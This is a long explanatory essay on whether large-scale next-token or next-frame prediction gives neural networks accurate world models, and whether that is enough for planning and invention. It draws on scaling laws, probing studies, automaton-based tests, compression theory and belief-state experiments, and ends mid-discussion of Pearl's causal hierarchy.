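# Does predicting the next token or frame at scale yield an accurate world model, and does it suffice for planning and invention?

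## The question and the training method behind it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Video models learn from recorded footage in much the same way. Nobody writes rules of grammar, geography or gravity into these systems, yet they translate, write programs and produce plausible footage of waves breaking on a beach. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Greenberg (2022) asked in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* why OpenAI's GPT-3, whose "single" task was to predict the next word, seemed to understand so many things.

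One answer is that a network can only become this good at predicting the next token or frame by building an internal model of the world that the text or film came from. The rival answer is that the network learns a huge, patchy collection of rules of thumb that work in the cases people usually try, and that it can neither plan nor do more than recombine what people have already worked out. Both camps are describing the same networks, so it helps to know what the training does.

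### How a transformer learns to predict

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed list of tens of thousands or more. The transformer turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes the rows through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, so that the row for "it" can take up information from the noun that "it" stands for. Each position can receive information only from earlier tokens. A second operation then reworks each row separately. After the last layer, the network converts each row into a probability for every token on the list.

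Suppose the text reads: "Put the kettle in the sink and the cup in the cupboard. The kettle is now in the". The true next token is "sink". The surprise at that token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. In base 2, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10. The loss is the average of this quantity over all T tokens of the text:

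L = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss. It adjusts all the parameters slightly at once, moves on to more text, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. To write something new, a program runs the finished model to get probabilities for the next token, picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The loss never reaches zero, even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many names could follow "She named the dog".

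The kettle sentence also shows why a low loss does not settle whether a network has an accurate world model. The network could put a high probability on "sink" because it keeps track of where the kettle is, or because it uses a shortcut, such as repeating the first place mentioned after the word "kettle". Both methods give the same loss here, and their predictions differ only in harder text, for instance when someone swaps the kettle and the cup. Because the loss is an average over every token, a model that always loses track of swapped kettles will have only a slightly higher loss if few sentences in the text depend on tracking such swaps.

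Video needs a different technique because a program can list every possible next token but not every possible next image. To train many video generators, developers add random noise to a recorded clip and train the network to recover the original, with the average squared error as the loss. To generate a clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description or earlier frames. Other developers cut frames into patches, encode each patch as a token and train the model to predict the tokens in order. In both cases the correct answer comes from the recording, just as it comes from the next word in text.

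A generated video can look right in each frame but be inconsistent over time. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives the example of a dog that runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, after which the love seat turns into a sofa. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, reports that training on video takes far more computing power than training on text, and that good footage is harder to collect and label.

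### What scaling has meant

Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, data and computation without changing its design or training objective. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Developers kept scaling because the loss kept falling in a regular way. The loss is usually summarized by the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove because the next token is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate A, B and the two exponents from smaller training runs and then forecast the loss of a larger one. The exponents are well below 1, so each further improvement requires a much larger increase in parameters and data than the last.

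The formula covers only loss, so researchers have to test the finished model to find out which abilities, such as playing chess or planning a journey, come with a given loss. The supply of data also sets a limit. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, conceded to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that there was some truth in the worry about running out of data, though he thought much more could still be gained from existing designs and data.

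### Three claims that people run together

The idea of a world model predates modern computers. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an animal or person may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality. He thought such a model would let it try out several actions mentally, see which turns out best, and only then act. The designers of the ocean liner *Queen Mary* similarly worked with a model in a tank, because testing hull shapes on full-size ships would have cost too much.

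Craik's proposal included both a model and a use for it, but later writers have not always kept both. As Quanta Magazine notes, researchers still disagree about what such a model must represent, how faithfully, and how to detect it. Il-Seok Oh's *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit world models. An explicit model is a component that engineers can run on its own. Given the present state and an action, it returns probabilities for the next state, and a planner can chain these predictions to simulate a future. An implicit model is structure inside a network that captures regularities of the world but can't be run on its own. Any world model that next-token prediction produces would be implicit.

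The dispute over prediction involves at least three claims. The *model claim* is that a network that becomes good enough at predicting recorded text or video acquires an accurate implicit world model. The *planning claim* is that such a predictor, with nothing added, can choose actions by their expected consequences for a goal. The *invention claim* is that it can produce a concept, method or theory that could not be reached by combining known parts in known ways.

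Having an accurate world model, planning and inventing are separate abilities, though people often argue as if evidence for one settled the others. A weather simulation models the atmosphere very well but does no planning. A delivery driver can plan a good round with a map that is ten years out of date. Many engineers understand their field and plan large projects without ever originating a theory, while natural selection produced the eye without a model of optics or a plan. Evidence that a network represents the positions of chess pieces therefore supports the claim that it has a world model, but showing that it can plan or invent takes a further argument.

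### Prediction alone, and prediction with additions

The main difficulty in judging whether prediction alone suffices is that no leading system of 2026 stops after the prediction stage, which companies call pretraining. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and receives a score for each. Oh sets out the standard formulation, in which the goal is to find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ rₜ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. For a language model, an action is a token, the state is the text so far, and the reward might be 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it isn't.

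The prediction loss compares the model's probabilities with text a person wrote, whereas a reward can favour reasoning that no person ever wrote, as long as it reaches the right answer. Sometimes the reward comes indirectly from people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that human judgements train a reward function, which then trains the model on text the model has produced.

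Developers also connect the trained model to other programs so that it can search the web, run code, or submit a proof to a checker and try again if the checker rejects it. Hassabis described several of DeepMind's best-known systems to Kantrowitz as hybrids. AlphaGo combines neural networks with a search through possible continuations of a Go game, and AlphaEvolve combines language models with an evolutionary method to discover new knowledge.

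A DeepMind model of this kind won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but the medal does not show what prediction can do by itself. Pretraining may have supplied the ability and the rewards only drawn it out, or the rewards and the search may have created a new ability. Failures are a little easier to interpret. If a predictor with these additions still cannot do something, the bare predictor probably can't either, although reinforcement learning sometimes damages one skill while it improves another. The clearest evidence on the three claims comes from pure predictors, models trained only to predict recorded data, and those are mostly small networks in laboratories.

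### Who holds which position

In the same 2023 interview, Sutskever gave the best-known defence of the claim that next-token prediction yields an accurate world model. He told Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He did not conclude, then or later, that scale alone was enough. In November 2025, as The Decoder (2025) reported, he called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" that was giving way to research. He afterwards clarified that scaled-up models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing.

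Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the language model "already has a very good world model" and that researchers don't understand how it works. But she told Scientific American that a deployed model does not take in a continuous stream of observations and update its picture of the world as it goes. She thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) is impossible without that.

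Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, rejects the claim that next-token prediction yields a world model. When Patel suggested in *Richard Sutton* that nobody could emulate trillions of tokens of internet text without a world model, Sutton answered that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He was still unconvinced a year later, though he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to the summary of his 2026 conversation in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

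Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, left Meta after twelve years to found AMI Labs, which launched in March 2026 with about a billion dollars in funding. He grants that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers them a dead end on the way to real intelligence. In a lecture that Goldman quotes, he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". His company still trains models to predict, but he wants to change what they predict.

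Hassabis disagrees with LeCun by name. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that he was sure large foundation models (big pretrained networks, including language models) would be a key component of AGI, and that the only open question was whether they would be the only one. He leans towards thinking AGI will need one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He has the most doubt about invention. Solving open mathematical problems seemed to him far from invention, and he wants to see something like a new theory of physics. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes a test he proposed for this, which uses a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911.

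Some of this disagreement is about what "world model" means. Sutton reserves the term for something that predicts the consequences of actions and corrects itself when its predictions are wrong. Kanazawa uses it for what a network has learned about how things are and how they work. They could agree on every measurement of the same network but disagree about whether it has a world model. Measurements can still settle whether what the network learned is accurate and how well it holds up in situations unlike the training data.

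### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI capabilities depend heavily on the answer to this question. If prediction at scale suffices for planning and invention, the timetable depends mainly on how fast companies can add chips, electricity and data, all of which forecasters can extrapolate. If one or two breakthroughs are missing, the date depends on when somebody has the ideas, which is hard to forecast from trend lines. Hassabis thinks breakthroughs are missing but still expects AGI fairly soon. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) gives his estimate as five to eight years. Prediction alone might well be insufficient while reinforcement learning, search and checking supply most of what it lacks. People who dismiss language models tend to overlook this possibility, in which they would be right that prediction is not enough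 but would underestimate how fast AI will advance.

The answer also matters for safety. Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have proposed building very capable systems that estimate what is true or likely and pursue no goals. Sutton told Patel that a language model's predictions do not influence the tokens it receives. He considers this a defect, but it is an advantage for a system meant only to predict. Such a system would still need an accurate world model, because its advice would be unreliable if its knowledge had gaps. The proposal is riskier if prediction also suffices for planning. Sutskever suggested to Patel that one could ask a strong enough predictor what a person of great insight and capability would do, even if no such person exists. A good answer would amount to a plan, which someone could carry out for their own goals even though the predictor has none.

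## What counts as an accurate implicit world model

Sutton and Kanazawa mean different things by "world model", and other researchers use the term in still other ways. At least four senses matter to the debate about prediction, and a network can have a world model in one sense but not in another.

Suppose developers train a transformer on millions of taxi rides through one city. Each ride is a list of tokens giving the starting intersection, the destination and then every move as a compass direction. The network never sees a map, so we can ask whether it has learned the street layout from the rides alone.

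### Four senses of the term

In the *representation* sense, the network has a map if researchers can read the taxi's current corner from its internal activity. They do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict the corner from that activity.

In the *behaviour* sense, the network has a map if its outputs fit the streets, whatever happens inside it. It must never propose a turn where there is no street, and it must allow the same onward routes from a corner however the taxi got there. A network can pass the probe test and fail this one, because the corner may be encoded in its activity but have no effect on the directions it gives.

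The *inductive bias* sense concerns how the network generalises when it learns a new task. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer certain kinds of rule when many fit the data. Suppose the developers give the trained network a few examples of a new task, such as saying which corners lie inside a parking zone. If the network generalises by place, it will give the same answer for a corner whichever route led there. If its answers depend on the last few turns instead, it isn't using a map for the new task, even if its directions were flawless. In 2025, Vafa and other researchers built a test of this kind, the inductive bias probe, and tried it on planetary orbits.

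The *control* sense requires the network to predict what an action would change. Drivers often leave an avenue because it is jammed, so rides that use side streets are slow in the records. A network trained on those records to predict arrival times could do well on recorded rides and still wrongly predict that leaving a clear avenue will make a driver late. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates passive models, which learn regularities from observations, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an action. Reinforcement learning researchers usually mean the control sense, as Sutton does when he denies that language models have a world model.

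### Reading a state from the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", give the representation sense an exact form. Let w be the state of the world, here the whole city with the taxi in it. An observation function α turns w into data, here the list of moves so far. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into internal activity. A function φ gives the simplified description that interests the researchers, here just the taxi's corner. The network contains a world model if there is a function g such that

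g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Both φ and g have to be simple. g is the probe, which researchers usually restrict to weighted sums of the activity values. A more powerful probe could work out the corner from the list of moves by itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

Even with a simple probe, the definition admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. For instance, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many social and geographic facts, so finding such facts inside a language model doesn't prove that the network derived them. A world model is *causal* if changing it changes the output in the expected way. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of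 Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network generated negative reviews when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

A small experiment shows why the "learned" condition matters. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained 15 small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states. All of them came within about 0.03 bits per token of the lowest possible loss, and a simple probe could estimate the probability of each hidden state from their activations. But the probe did about as well on an untrained transformer with random parameters. The information was easy to extract from the recent tokens, and training had added little to it. This is a single-author preprint about tiny networks, so it doesn't cast doubt on probing in general, but it suggests that a probe's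 accuracy means little unless it is compared with the result for an untrained network.

### The world as a finite automaton

The standard definition for the behaviour sense comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They assume the world is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, a finite list of tokens, a starting state and a rule that gives the next state for every state and token. Illegal tokens lead to a reject state that the machine can't leave. In the taxi example, a state is the current corner together with the destination, and a token is a compass direction. Any list of directions leads to exactly one state. Board games with fixed rules fit the same description.

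Let L_W(q) be the set of all token sequences that are legal from state q, and let L_m(s) be the set of all sequences to which the model m gives a positive probability after it has seen sequence s. The model *recovers* the world if

L_W(q) = L_m(s) for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

After any route to a corner, in other words, the model must allow all the legal continuations and no others.

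Vafa and colleagues then prove that a model recovers the world if and only if its next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every legal sequence it gives positive probability to all the legal next tokens and no others. A single token is a continuation of length one, so a model that is right about all continuations is right about the next token. Conversely, a sequence is legal exactly when each of its steps is legal, so a model that is right about every step is right about the whole sequence.

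This result implies that a perfect next-token predictor would have a perfect world model in the behaviour sense, but it does not settle the question in favour of prediction. The predictor must be exact on every legal sequence, including absurd routes that no training set contains. The result also concerns only which tokens the model allows, whereas the training loss depends on how probable it makes them. No real transformer meets the condition literally, because transformers give every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to choose a cut-off, usually 0.01, below which they treat a token as disallowed.

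### Why nearly exact prediction is not nearly recovery

A model whose predictions are 99% correct can have recovered much less than 99% of the world. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid with 7 columns and n rows until the grid is full, even if somebody gets four in a row before then. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

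A model that ignores the game and always gives each of the 7 columns a probability of 1/7 is wrong only when it picks a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, it has 1,001 possible heights, so the share of states in which no column is full is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. The model therefore predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states without any information about the board. With only six rows, the share would be (6/7)⁷, or 34%. The model is the same in both games, so its high score in the first comes entirely from the size of the board.

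The next-move test fails because very different boards can allow the same next moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, shows why a test should compare longer continuations instead. For any two different states in the smallest automaton that describes a language, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, but it may be long. For example, two boards might differ only in the third column, which has room for four more discs on one board and three on the other. The same moves are legal on both until three more discs have been played in that column, after which a fourth is legal only on the first board.

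Given two states, Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode *interior* as the set of continuations that are legal from both. The *boundary* contains the continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and whose tokens before the last are legal from both. For one pair of boards in their paper, the shortest sequence in the boundary has 4 moves and the longest has 30. A network that confuses two such boards can pass many next-move tests before the confusion shows.

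Two measures build on this idea. The *compression* measure uses two different sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same corner with the same destination. The true boundary between them is empty, so a network gets a perfect score if it accepts the same continuations after both. In practice, the measure samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after the first sequence, and the network fails if it rejects any of them after the second.

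The *distinction* measure uses sequences that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the network accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Its precision is the share of the network's distinctions between the two sequences that are real.

A network needs to do well on both compression and distinction. The model that guesses uniformly in Connect-4 has perfect compression because it treats all boards alike, including identical ones, but its distinction recall is zero. A network that treated every history as unique would have the opposite problem. A network trained on random routes through Manhattan came close to this, with near-perfect distinction but a compression score of only 50%. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn, so the failures appeared only in longer continuations.

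These measures are strict and in places arbitrary. With a cut-off of 0.01, a turn with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another counts as a disagreement, and one disagreement fails the pair. A low compression score shows that the network's outputs depend on the route taken, but not that the network has nothing like a map. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the cut-off as ad hoc and to the restriction to finite automata. They test for *soundness* instead. A model is sound if, after every legal sequence that can continue, the token it chooses is legal. In cumulative Connect-4, a program that always outputs one column with room is sound even if it never allows the other legal moves. Soundness is therefore an easier standard than recovery, though the program still has to keep track of which columns are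 full.

Theory also gives a reason to ask for less than full recovery. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can in general learn a language exactly from samples, even if a finite automaton describes it, though soundness is at least possible under reasonable assumptions. This limit applies to any method that learns only from examples of legal sequences, so falling short of full recovery is not evidence of a weakness peculiar to next-token prediction. The choice of examples also matters, because strong chess players avoid bad moves as reliably as illegal ones, and a network trained only on their games has little basis for telling the two apart. It is more useful to ask how far a network falls short and in which situations.

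### Lookup tables, heuristics and video

A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a stored list. By the behavioural definition, it would have a perfect world model. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game at all, which is one reason they define the term by what is inside the network. The disagreement matters less for a city, because nobody could list all the routes.

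A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works because of some regularity in the training data. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs. It learned to associate rulers with cancer because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. This rule raised its score on similar photographs, but it would fail in any clinic that photographs harmless moles with a ruler, whereas a model of the disease would still work there.

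Real networks probably mix the two. In his talk *Language Models as World Models* (2024), Jacob Andreas of MIT describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues gave language models instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, then used a probe to read each beaker's contents from the models' activity. The probe was right for about 76% of beakers, but assuming that nothing ever changed would have been right for 63%. Later work found that much of the remaining gap could come from tracking which beakers had been emptied. Andreas said that none of the shortcuts his group tried quite matched the probe. He took this as slight evidence of something deeper, which seems fair given how small the gap is.

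A video model can produce realistic pictures and still be wrong about how a scene behaves. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, separate errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. Viewers can easily overlook the blurred texture, but a planner that relied on the shattering glass would learn the wrong cause. World Labs, which sells world models and so has an interest in the distinction, makes a similar point in *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026). It calls a system a renderer if it outputs only what a viewer would see, and a simulator if it outputs the state of the scene in a form that other programs can compute with. The buildings in a generated drone shot, for example, may look flawless from above but lose their structure when somebody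 tries to drive between them.

### Accurate about what, and for what use

Andreas suggests treating "being a model" as a matter of degree, and ranking models by the questions they can be used to answer. A printed map of the solar system shows how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, but not where either will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model, can show when the planets will next line up. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because its maker built the present orbits into the gears. Answering that question requires a simulation that computes the gravitational pull between the bodies. In August 2024, Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate ordinary text, and thought they might rank higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps.

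On this view, calling a world model "accurate" means little unless one specifies the domain and the level of detail. Li and colleagues call a world model *local* if it works only for some states of the world, and they suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. The automaton for taxi rides includes corners and legal turns but not distances or traffic, so a network could recover it perfectly and still lack the information needed to determine which of two routes is shorter.

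The remaining choice is what the model will be used for. The London Underground diagram is badly wrong about distances and directions, but passengers can plan journeys with it because they mostly need to know which stations connect. Someone who used it to decide whether to walk would often go wrong. The use also determines how much each error matters. A network that gives good directions on the usual routes but bad ones after an unusual detour will suit a passenger on an ordinary trip. An ambulance driver who meets a closed road needs the network to be right in states that the records hardly contain.

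## The argument that good enough prediction requires a world model

Training does not explicitly require a network to build a map of a city or keep track of a kettle. If a network learns such a model, it is because the model lowers the loss. Anyone who thinks prediction must yield a world model therefore has to show that such a model lowers the loss enough for training to produce it, and that no simpler method lowers it as much. Ilya Sutskever made the best-known argument that prediction requires a world model.

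### Sutskever's argument in four premises

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sutskever told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a network trained to predict the next word in many different internet texts is "learning a world model". He said the network has to represent the process that produced the text in order to compress its correlations really well, though it may look as if it learns only the correlations. He called text "a projection of the world" (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). In a longer passage from the same talk, he described the result as a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of people, their motives and their situations (quoted in Miessler, *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, 2026). He told Patel much the same that month, adding that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token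 prediction.

These were conversations, and he left out some steps. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A model can reach the lowest possible loss only if it uses everything in the earlier text that bears on the next token.
2. What bears on the next token includes the state of the world that produced the text.
3. Scaling brings the loss close to its lowest possible value.
4. The solution that training finds is the mechanism that really produced the text, because that mechanism is the most compact way to predict it.

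Mathematics nearly settles the premise about the lowest loss. The other premises depend on facts about text, scaling and training, and are much easier to doubt.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever talks about compression because any good predictor can be turned into a good compressor, and vice versa. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951. A method called arithmetic coding links prediction to compression. *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024) illustrates it with messages made only of the letters A and B, where A has a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2.

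The coder starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1. It assigns the first 80% of the range to A and the rest to B, keeps the part that matches the message's first letter, and divides that part in the same proportions for the next letter. The message AB leaves the range from 0.64 to 0.8. Its width is 0.16, the product of the two letters' probabilities, and the binary digits 1011 are enough to identify it. A more likely message leaves a wider range and needs fewer digits. The coder needs about −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, which is the message's total surprise. Training a model to minimise its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress as much as possible, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out.

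Suppose the text really comes from a probability distribution Q, while the model's predictions amount to a distribution P. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) gives the average code length as the cross-entropy H(Q, P), which splits into two parts:

H(Q, P) = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the text, the minimum loss that E represents in the scaling formula. Shannon proved that no lossless code can be shorter than this on average. D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(Q/P) over text drawn from Q. It measures the extra surprise from predicting with P instead of Q. It is never negative and is zero only if P equals Q for every text that can occur.

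This proves the premise about the lowest loss. If a detail in the earlier text changes the true odds of the next token and the model ignores it, P differs from Q and the loss is above its minimum. But the proof covers only texts that Q can produce, because the loss doesn't depend on what the model predicts after a text that never occurs.

### Tracking a hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple process to show what prediction requires when the state of the world is hidden. The process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. It has three states, one for each step in the cycle, but an observer sees only the digits.

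Suppose the observer joins at an unknown point, gives each state a probability of 1/3, and sees a 0. The fixed 0 would have produced it for certain, the fixed 1 could not have, and the random bit would have produced it half the time:

- fixed 0: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- fixed 1: 1/3 × 0 = 0
- random bit: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

These add up to 1/2, so the digit was the fixed 0 with probability 2/3 and the random bit with probability 1/3. A 1 follows the fixed 0 and a 0 follows the random bit, so the next digit is a 1 with probability 2/3.

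Knowing the state greatly reduces the loss. Zeros and ones are equally common, so a predictor that uses only their frequencies has a loss of 1 bit per digit. Using the last digit as well lowers it to about 0.92 bits. Once the position in the cycle is known, only the random bit is uncertain, so the loss averages 1/3 of a bit per digit, the lowest possible.

Shai and colleagues call the observer's probabilities for the hidden states a *belief state*. Two belief states can give the same odds for the next digit and still differ. After 0 1, the observer knows that the random bit is next. After 1 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The odds are even in both cases, but if the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that stored only the odds for the next digit could not get both right. This is the strongest theoretical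 reason to think that next-token prediction makes a network learn about more than the next token.

### Belief states inside trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether real networks keep such distinctions. They trained small transformers on processes with three to five hidden states and used linear regression to read the belief states from the networks' activity. For one three-state process, the theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal, which became clearer as training went on. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression no longer recovered it.

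In that process, the next-token odds already determine the belief state, so it can't show whether the network keeps more than those odds. Another test uses a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token odds, and the trained transformer still separated them. True distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token odds accounted for 31%.

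The belief states could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. There is some theoretical reason to expect something like this, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens and so doesn't have to carry everything it needs in one internal state. A recurrent network does have to, so a proof that this state must contain all the information relevant to the future applies to it. For transformers, Shai and colleagues offer the same conclusion only as a hypothesis. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that a model can predict every next token perfectly even though the activity that feeds its output is not a belief state. For example, if every text is a random letter, a dash and the same letter again, a dash always follows the first letter. The activity that feeds the output at that point doesn't need to encode the letter,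 because the model can look it up later.

Training tends to arrange belief states in a neat, readable geometry, but perfect prediction does not require it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set parameters that predicts the two-random-bits process perfectly, even though its belief states are not linearly readable.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied this question in six open language models with up to about nine billion parameters. They wrote the output of 40 hidden processes as strings of 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F", and gave them to the models without further training. Most of the processes were new, so the models had probably not seen them before. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the models' activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families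 of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities could explain. The result was mixed for the third family. In the fourth, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so this kind of test can't show which of the two the models represent.

Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the part of the models' activity that encoded the belief state at the last ten positions. The models' predictions moved towards those that fitted the inserted belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. So the models use this part of their activity, but it is unclear whether they use anything in it beyond the current next-token odds.

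I would not read too much into the high R² values. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well, and the probes scored surprisingly high even on letter sequences with little or no memory. The models' predictions were also far from ideal. The model they report in most detail was typically as accurate as a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters.

Real text is also far more complicated than these processes. Shai and colleagues note that a full belief state for a board game or natural language would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress it. Nobody yet knows what information it would discard.

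### Whether the compact solution is the true one

In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever explained why he thought training finds real structure. The ideal compressor of a data set is the shortest program that outputs it. No procedure can find that program in general, but a neural network is a kind of small computer, and training searches through the programs it can run. He presented this as an analogy, and it does not prove that training finds the shortest program or that the shortest program is the true one.

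Some evidence suggests that transformers tend to learn compact solutions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens that did not reveal the five parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The network's activity shrank to about 10 dimensions during training, although it had room for far more.

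The researchers then made the five processes depend on one another, so that tracking them separately lost information. The networks still learned the separate version first, and added dimensions only gradually as training reduced the loss. The compact solution was wrong here, and the networks abandoned it only because its errors added enough to the loss. Whether training corrects a compact but wrong model of the world may therefore depend on how much its errors add to the loss.

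### How close scaling gets, and what a rare fact is worth

Researchers usually give the loss of large models in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted the scaling formula to several hundred training runs and estimated that the lowest possible loss on their text was about 1.69 nats per token. By their formula, the loss of their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was about 0.25 nats higher. On average, it gave the true token a probability about 22% lower than an ideal predictor would. Halving the gap would take roughly eight times as many parameters and twelve times as much text. Sutskever himself told Patel in November 2025 that he doubted a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

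As with the swapped kettles, a model can lack a great many facts even when its loss is close to the floor. Suppose knowing a fact doubles the probability a model gives the right token, say from 1/4 to 1/2, on one token in a million. That lowers the loss on that token by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the average loss by about 0.0000007 nats per token. A model could lack a hundred thousand such facts and have a loss only 0.07 nats higher. Estimates of the floor differ by more than that. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's data in 2024, they got about 1.82 nats instead of 1.69.

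Treating prediction as compression gives a good reply. Over ten trillion tokens, the fact matters ten million times and saves ten million bits, while storing it might take a few hundred bits, so an ideal compressor would keep it. It would leave out a fact that mattered for only ten tokens, because storing that fact would take more bits than it saved.

Facts also share causes. Sutskever's talk describes a thought experiment where a good compressor makes two files smaller by compressing them together than separately, because it uses the patterns in one to predict the other. Similarly, a model of how containers work helps predict text about kettles, drawers and suitcases, so training reinforces it whenever any of them comes up. But real networks have limited parameters and training time, and a fact that matters for one token in a million affects only about four tokens in a batch of four million.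 A network will therefore probably learn common mechanisms well but be unreliable about rare exceptions and unusual combinations.

### What text leaves undetermined

The premise that the next token depends on the state of the world is plainly true of some text. A network can predict a tide table better if it can work out the tides, and a computer program's output better if it can run the program. But most text depends on the world only through a writer. To predict an eighteenth-century chemistry book, a network needs the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off. Sutskever's 2025 description of the training data as the world "as projected by people onto text" allows for this.

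Causation poses a deeper difficulty. Oh summarises the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three kinds of question. *Association* questions are about what seeing one thing reveals about another, written P(y | x). *Intervention* questions are about what would happen if somebody did something, written P(y | do(x)). *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

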